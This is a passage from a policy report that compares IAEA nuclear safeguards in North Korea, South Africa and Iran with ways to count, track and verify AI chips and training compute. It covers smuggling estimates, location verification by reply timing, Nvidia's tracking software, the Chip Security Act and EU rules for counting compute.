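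Accountancy played a larger part in North Korea than in Iraq, although the evidence came from isotope analysis. North Korea had to declare a specific quantity and date, which inspectors could then prove wrong. A vague assurance that the programme was peaceful would have been much harder to disprove.

### South Africa: rebuilding the books

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after secretly building and dismantling six nuclear weapons. It declared its stock of highly enriched uranium that autumn but did not mention the bombs. Its plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, had produced the uranium between the late 1970s and 1990, outside safeguards.

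The IAEA could weigh and analyse the declared stock, but it also had to judge whether South Africa had declared all its material. Inspectors went through years of the plant's operating records and compared the uranium that went in with the enriched uranium and waste that came out. Any uranium-235 that went in but didn't come out in the waste should have been in the product.

The method has the same weakness as the balance at a reprocessing plant. If an enrichment plant has left 300 tonnes of waste containing about 0.3% uranium-235, an error of 0.01 percentage points in that measurement makes the calculated product wrong by 30 kg of uranium-235, more than one significant quantity. Inspectors at first found an apparent discrepancy of this general kind in South Africa's balance. Closer study of the waste and operating history reduced it but could not eliminate it.

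In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team, and South Africa let them visit former weapons sites, question staff and see the remaining records. The inspectors concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. They also found no sign that any part of the weapons programme had survived.

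South Africa is the strongest case for using records to judge whether a state's declaration is complete, but its government wanted inspectors to believe it and gave them more access than its safeguards agreement required. The remaining uncertainty in the uranium balance would have looked more serious if the government had refused to answer questions.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA changed its rules in response to Iraq, drawing also on its experience in North Korea and South Africa. In 1992 the Board asked states to send design information for a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the earlier rule, a state could normally wait until 180 days before the plant received nuclear material, so it could legally have built most of an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

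The larger change was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. It is a separate agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement, and more than 130 states have brought one into force. It extends the state's duties in two main ways.

Besides its nuclear material, the state must declare its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and similar equipment, and its exports of specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. These rules would have covered Iraq's separation magnets, which its original agreement covered only once nuclear material was involved.

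Inspectors also get wider access, known as complementary access. They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other places the state has declared and ask to take samples at places it has not declared. The state may hide commercial or military secrets, for example by covering equipment or restricting the route, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there.

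Environmental sampling makes short visits useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion atoms, enough to measure the proportions of its isotopes. The share of uranium-235 in natural uranium is almost the same everywhere, so a particle with 20% must have come from enrichment. Removing every particle from the walls and floor is much harder than removing equipment, which a crew can do in a night.

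Inspectors use the protocol to look for contradictions between the state's declarations, the samples, satellite images and trade records, rather than to check every declared place in turn. This isn't counting, and it doesn't make the material balance more precise.

### Iran: losing an accurate count

Iran's case tested both halves of this system. Iran had applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021, after the agency had begun investigating undeclared work. In May 2025 the agency completed an assessment of four locations where Iran had carried out nuclear activities or kept material without declaring it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the assessment showed clear violations but no evidence of a current secret programme. Inspectors had detected uranium traces at the sites, according to ABC News' *UN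 nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The count of Iran's declared uranium had not revealed them. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Until then the inspectors had a good count of the declared stock. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's estimate for 13 June 2025:

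| Uranium enriched up to | Amount | Most uranium-235 it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg |

All of this was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms. The 60% material alone came to more than ten significant quantities, and the 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels came to about five. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the rest from the plants' operating records.

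Since the attacks, the agency has lost continuity of knowledge of this stock, meaning an unbroken, trustworthy record that the material inspectors measured has stayed in place and unchanged. Inspectors maintain that record with seals, cameras and repeated visits. Once it breaks, they have to find the material and measure it again.

By June 2026 the agency could no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock. Early that year, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan where Iran had stored the 20% and 60% material, but they could not show whether the vehicles were there to remove uranium, repair the site or protect it. In September, The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the agency believed more than 200 kg of the 60% material remained at one site.

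The uncertainty matters because most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Starting from uranium enriched to 60% and leaving 20% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant needs about 60 units of separative work to produce one significant quantity at 90%, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium. In theory, 150 centrifuges doing 5 units a year each could do this in a month, so a state with a hidden stock would need only a small hidden plant.

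The agency doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has, either. Iran stopped giving it access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing. Losing count of the centrifuges is the closest nuclear precedent for losing an inventory of AI chips. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency had planned to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential November report in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

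As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and material and would explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, agreed to new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled them in November. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, inspectors stopped work once more.

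Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the November report, describes a brief chance of a settlement. In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council over the earlier finding about undeclared sites, though by then the missing stock had become the more urgent problem.

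When the Board met again in November, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attacks had not damaged. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors from returning (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)). The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but does not accept that a state may suspend its safeguards agreement.

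The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium. It wrote in its November report, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. If inspectors return, they may still find a shortfall hard to interpret, because the bombing could have buried some containers and ruptured others. They could use an accurate opening stock to work out how much uranium to look for, but not to learn what had happened to any they could not find.

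### Which tools an AI regime could borrow

In these cases, inspectors mainly used accountancy to check that declarations were correct, and evidence from outside the accounts to check that they were complete. South Africa was a partial exception, because its production records helped with both. Inspectors needed access for either check. An AI regime could adopt similar accounting fairly easily, but some of the best evidence for completeness depends on physical properties that chips and computation do not have.

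| IAEA tool | Depends on radiation or isotopes? | Could an AI regime use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray and neutron detectors | Yes | No |
| Laboratory analysis of nuclear material | Yes | No |
| Environmental sampling | Yes | No |
| Dating plutonium by its decay | Yes | No |
| Item counts and serial numbers | No | Yes, for chips |
| Matching suppliers' and receivers' reports | No | Yes, for chip sales |
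| Seals and cameras | No | Partly: a seal can show that nobody has removed a chip, but not that the chip is idle |
| Design information and checks of buildings | No | Yes, for data centres |
| Operating records | No | Yes, if inspectors can detect false entries |
| Satellite images, trade data and tips | No | Yes |
| Short-notice access | No | Yes, if governments agree to it |

Besides measuring declared material, the tools in the first four rows supplied the firmest evidence that North Korea's and Iran's declarations were incomplete. A state cannot easily change the isotopes in its waste, and the IAEA can collect the samples itself. Other governments therefore do not have to trust American or Israeli intelligence, which they may suspect of serving a political purpose. North Korea made that objection to the American satellite photographs.

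A forbidden training run leaves nothing in a data centre like the nuclear particles that settle on a facility's walls. The nearest substitute is the snapshots of model weights that Shavit wanted chips to keep. Chip makers would have to provide for these in advance, whereas plutonium's decay produces evidence without its owner's cooperation.

An AI regime would therefore depend more on the tools inspectors used to expose Iraq's weapons program and confirm South Africa's disarmament. Those tools worked under unusual conditions. Iraq had lost a war and had to open its sites, and South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted to prove it. Neither resembles a powerful state still competing for a lead in AI. Iran's experience also gives such a state a new reason for caution, since a register of sensitive sites would help anyone planning to attack them.

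If a state shut inspectors out, a chip inventory would probably become outdated faster than a uranium inventory. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and the attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, so the June 2025 figures are still a useful starting point for inspectors. An 18-month-old register of chips would omit every chip the state had made or bought since.

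## Can the world's AI chips be counted and tracked?

No international body keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Outside researchers estimate the stock from company accounts and trade records, and the sum has the same form as the balance for a nuclear plant:

made + imported − exported − retired = present

The figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The sales and trade figures are from its *AI chips*, and the approximate size of the stock of chips is from a correction in its *Changelog*.

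| Term | Best figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Made | The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Estimated from company accounts |
| Imported and exported | Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China | Estimated from customs and production records |
| Retired | No firm figure | Assumed to be small |
| Present | About 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Calculated from sales |

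Customs records come closest to a measurement, but they mostly give the value of a shipment of servers, so researchers have to work out how many chips were inside. They have to convert company accounts in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, and that together they were as fast as 2 million H100s. It compares chips by dividing each one's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

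Retired chips matter little to the total for now. If sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold every year, chips more than three years old hold only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold (1 ÷ 2.5³), so scrapping every one of them would have shrunk the stock by only that much. They make up a larger share of the number of chips, because older chips are slower, and that share will rise if sales growth slows.

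The last term is the weakest. Unlike a nuclear plant's closing stock, the 20 million is calculated from records. Nobody has taken a physical inventory to check it, so there is no figure for material unaccounted for. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some chips belonging to the software company Oracle from another category. Correcting this cut the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That many H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in three days.

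A real inventory would be easiest where ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could account for most of the stock by visiting these five American companies, but the other 29% includes the chips that have caused most of the problems.

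### The smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought many there anyway. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, without naming its source. The closest match is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates 466,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.09 million. Because many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100, this equals about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

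Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 280,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on towards China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.

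Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a 25% detection rate implies that smugglers moved 520,000 in total. A 10% rate implies 1.3 million, and an 80% rate implies about 160,000. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

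The second route multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth to the result for chips that buyers had imported without a dealer.

The first route gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but both ranges are so wide that disagreement was unlikely. The second route also draws on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand.

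These figures allow a rough balance for China. Epoch AI describes nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which implies a recorded supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips gives a stock of between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. An inspector relying on the legal records would have missed between a fifth and more than half of China's AI compute.

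### Nvidia's half a percent

Nvidia has described the problem very differently. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reported that the company also argued that building large data centres with smuggled chips was not technically or economically feasible. By October 2026 Nvidia accepted that some diversion had occurred, but called it a "nonfactor". A spokesperson said the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

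Nvidia's figure of half a percent and Epoch AI's estimate are closer than they look. Nvidia's figure covers only cases that courts have dealt with, and half a percent of a world stock of 20 million would be 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate, which tries to include undetected smuggling, is only about 3% of the world stock but a third of China's stock.

For safeguards, the absolute number matters more than either percentage. If someone gathered 660,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in under five days. Most of the black market seems to be more scattered. Press investigations found many sellers with dozens of chips each, and one who described orders of 200 to 300 at a time. But Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that some shipments involve 10,000 chips that go straight into a data centre.

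On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (quoted in Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those, often through distributors. Huang testified that Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey export rules but sees little of what happens after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. No system like the matched reports of nuclear senders and receivers tracks a server through three or four resales.

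The Megaspeed case shows what a balance for one owner would look like. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

The gap could have an innocent explanation, such as chips in storage. Before the hearing, Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But a count of chips in use would leave out any still in their boxes. Huang later testified that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed after the company would not let Nvidia staff open certain boxes at one site. He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. Megaspeed denies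 wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. The IAEA, by contrast, could report a stock as unverified if its inspectors could not check it, without proving that anything was missing.

Customs records provide a second check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, customs services can classify the same goods differently, so a mismatch can only indicate where to investigate.

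C4ADS, an American non-profit, traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along suspicious routes through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the C4ADS report counted only shipments whose paperwork named the chips.

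### Chips that China makes

Unlike smuggled chips, chips made in Chinese factories never pass through a supply chain with American records. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

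If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold from 20 million H100-equivalents during 2026, manufacturers added about 30 million. If Nvidia made half of those, 4% of its output would be 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China in two years. This figure is a ceiling and depends on an assumed share for Nvidia, but it suggests that domestic production already leaves a gap in any outside count comparable to the one left by smuggling.

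Inspectors with full access to Nvidia and its suppliers would probably learn less each year about the chips China was adding. Beijing discourages companies from buying American chips, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

### Finding a chip by the delay of its replies

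Chips that pass through a monitored supply chain might report their location after sale. In 2025, American investigators had to hide tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Hiding trackers works for a few suspicious shipments but not for millions of chips over several years.

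The leading alternative is to time a chip's replies over the internet. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip is answering, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

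This comes to 150 km per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually less than 100 km per millisecond.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 km of that server. A reply from southern China, more than 1,500 km away, would take at least 10 milliseconds. The chip's holder can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence of where the chip is. A slow reply could mean that the chip has moved or that the network is congested, and no reply could mean that someone has switched the chip off. Inspectors would have to follow up both, as nuclear inspectors do when they find a broken seal.

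*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes locating chips with landmark servers as much less precise than satellite navigation but precise enough for export controls. The method is also harder to fool, since a chip's owner can imitate satellite signals, and it avoids the problem that those signals do not reach well inside data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

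Estimates of the cost are all low. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates may differ because of whether the operator needs its own servers, since one trial with H100 chips used servers rented from Google. Even $12.5 million is roughly the price of 400 of the chips in the Supermicro case.

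CSET's 2026 study compared signal timing with physical, video and postal inspections, inventory software, and ways of locating chips by satellite or through the networks they connect to. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four of the study's conditions, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise and his co-authors then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. They still recommend inspections for following up suspicious results, and Tavenner reports that they think signal timing has serious limitations. Signal timing could raise smugglers' costs and give investigators leads, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

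Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, and another device could then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy. Their method recognised up to 100% of the chips in small tests, but a safeguards regime would need it to work on millions. Timed replies are also useful only if a chip already has a registered owner and location, so they would keep an existing inventory up to date but could not create one.

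Even an accurate location may reveal little about who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification cannot distinguish between these cases. A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad without moving any.

### What Nvidia tracks, and what Congress may require

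Nvidia already has a tool that does some of this, called Fleet Intelligence. A data centre's operator installs the software on its servers, where it reads information from the chips, including their locations, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 and launched it for general use in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

The first version of Nvidia's monitoring software was voluntary and could not disable a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia later required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status.

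On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia went further and said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, so that they could show the Commerce Department which chips they had and where. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the tool's coverage at more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of these were B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as H100s by Epoch AI's figures, they would amount to little more than 1% of the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

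TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when foreign neoclouds must start using its Fleet Intelligence software or how audits would verify locations. The software runs on the H100's generation and the two that followed, but it confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer two. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse. Smugglers would not install the software, so its main use against them would be to reveal chips that had stopped reporting.

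The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would turn voluntary tracking into a legal duty. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms, which might include regular location checks, before sending them abroad. They would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill rules out any mechanism that could disable a chip.

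Chip companies objected in 2025 that the bill's requirements were burdensome and needed a technical review first. They also feared losing foreign customers, and Chinese authorities had already raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips. Some critics called the bill's 180-day compliance deadline too short, since a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years. Supporters reply that the chips already contain the keys and that a software update would be enough.

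By November 2026 the Senate had added the bill to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would work to keep the measure in the final text. President Trump had not endorsed it. In early December lawmakers were still pushing to include it.

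If the Act passes, it will give the United States something close to a register of the advanced chips it exports. The records will not cover Chinese chips and will belong to American companies. An international inspectorate would also need landmark servers that neither side suspected the other of controlling.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

Any register will miss some chips, so inspectors would also have to search for the places where people were using them. Working chips use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Sastry and colleagues' figure of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s implies at least 1.25 kilowatts for each chip before cooling. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, the size of a site determines both its power use and how long it would take to finish a forbidden run:

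| H100s at one site | Power before cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |

To reach a limit of 10^26 operations within a year, a secret project would need roughly 8,000 H100s or more at one site or several linked sites. Intelligence agencies could look for its power supply, cooling equipment and construction work, although other industries also use that much power. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month using about as much electricity as a large hospital. Inspectors would be very unlikely to identify such a building from satellite images and power records. Newer chips do more work per watt, so inspectors will need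 to find smaller sites with each generation.

Inspectors have a list of the cans in a plutonium store but not of the buildings that might contain a hidden data centre, so any estimate of their chance of finding one has to rest on an assumption. If they had a 25% chance of finding a particular hidden site in each year that it existed, and it took two years to build, they would have a 44% chance of finding it before it opened. If they missed it, a 29-day run would give them only a 2% chance of finding it. A yearly chance of 60% would raise these figures to 84% and 7%. Almost all the warning comes during construction, and a state that moved chips into an existing building would avoid much of that stage.

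Supply records can also help inspectors find a hidden data centre, because it has to get its chips from somewhere. But records alone cannot rule out a project that needs no more chips than the uncertainty in the count. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 13 sites of 100,000 each. Purchase records are more useful when inspectors compare them with what the buyer could plausibly use. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the front company could neither store nor use as many servers as it was buying.

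Most of what outsiders know about chip smuggling came from tips, company disclosures, customs data and checks on foreign buyers. CSET counts more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed this way. Any of the people who install the machines, pay the electricity bill or write the software might talk. The same kind of evidence revealed Iraq's nuclear programme, and it is equally hard to plan around because nobody can predict when a witness will come forward.

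Chips in use can also leave digital traces. In October 2026 Lava, a security company, reported finding 4,724 Nvidia chips at internet addresses in China through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. They included 374 from the Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China. Lava warned that internet traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its findings did not establish any breach of export rules.

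A finished model also carries a trace of the chips used to train it. Before training begins, the chips fill the model with random starting numbers, in a pattern that depends on how many processing units each chip has. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, reproduced this step and matched the patterns in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, to Blackwell chips. It could also roughly estimate how many chips the developers had used. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the method needs published weights and cannot show where the chips were, so a developer that had rented them legally abroad would leave the same trace as one that had smuggled them.

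## Can inspectors tell what general-purpose chips are used for?

Inspectors who doubt a plutonium measurement can reweigh the container, but they can't remeasure the computation used in a finished training run. Someone has to record it as it happens, or reconstruct it later from logs, electricity records and saved copies of the model's weights. Governments would also have to agree on which operations to count.

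### Which operations count

Making a model involves several kinds of computing. In pre-training, the long first stage, a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program marks the attempts, and further training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers also generate synthetic data (text that one model writes for training another) and run experiments that fail. A model's "training compute" could mean all of this or only part of it.

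The European Union had to decide which compute to count, because its AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In an annex to its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

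Consider an imaginary developer that trains a model with 200 billion weights on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For many language models, the annex gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Pre-training therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The other amounts in the table are assumptions.

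| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Yes |
| Generating the synthetic data that the developer used | 0.2 | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the developer threw away | 1.8 | Yes |
| Training the scoring model for reinforcement learning | 0.3 | No |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 | No |
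| Testing the model | 0.1 | No |
| Training the older, larger model that wrote the synthetic data | 25 | No |

Under the Commission's rules, the total is 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the limit. A narrower rule that counted only the operations that directly adjust the weights would give 8.4 × 10^24, below the limit. If the developer also had to count its scoring model, failed experiments and tests, the total would be 12.8 × 10^24. Including the older model would raise it to 37.8 × 10^24.

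In this example, counting the discarded data puts the developer over the limit. The Commission counts them because a developer that keeps the best 10 of 100 samples had to generate all 100. However, it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Under that wording, the developer could get below the limit by publishing its synthetic data.

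These exemptions suit a regulator that relies mostly on developers' own estimates, but they would be harder to apply in a treaty between rivals. If an inspector found 2 × 10^24 FLOP of unexplained work, the developer might say it was a failed experiment whose results it had deleted.

The European Commission also accepts compute estimates if the true total is within 30% of the reported figure, partly because developers may have to make them before training ends. A developer could therefore report 10^25 operations when the true total was 1.3 × 10^25. By comparison, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1% in the plutonium balance of a large reprocessing plant.

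Another company may continue the training later. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A second company could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the example model without crossing that line, bringing the total to 13.4 × 10^24. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such fine-tuning as a loophole in compute rules, along with transferring a larger model's abilities to a smaller one and enlarging a model after its initial training.

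### Four claims and six layers

Even with agreed counting rules, inspectors would need evidence that developers had followed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness and divides the task into checking four claims: that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the declared chips ran no other large jobs, and that nobody had a large hidden cluster. A violator would need to defeat only one of these checks.

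Not every rule needs all four. To enforce a cap on the number of chips a country may own, inspectors only need to look for undeclared chips. A limit on training also requires them to find out what the declared chips were used for.

The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. It has six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims without the others:

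| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The code and data that the chip processes | Researchers have repeatedly broken similar features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, with repeated samples of the work | Power use and other physical signs, saved stages of each job | Wide margins of error, and several unsolved ways to fake records |
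| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and similar sources | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but nobody has built a complete version of any technical layer and tested it against attacks.

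### Records made by the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only with system software that an approved party has signed. That software could make the chip produce a signed certificate for each job, identifying the code and data used to produce a set of weights. Such certificates would extend Shavit's idea of taking snapshots of the weights.

Another feature, confidential computing, seals off part of a chip so that even its owner can't see or alter what happens there. An inspector's test program could run on a developer's model inside the sealed area and release only the result.

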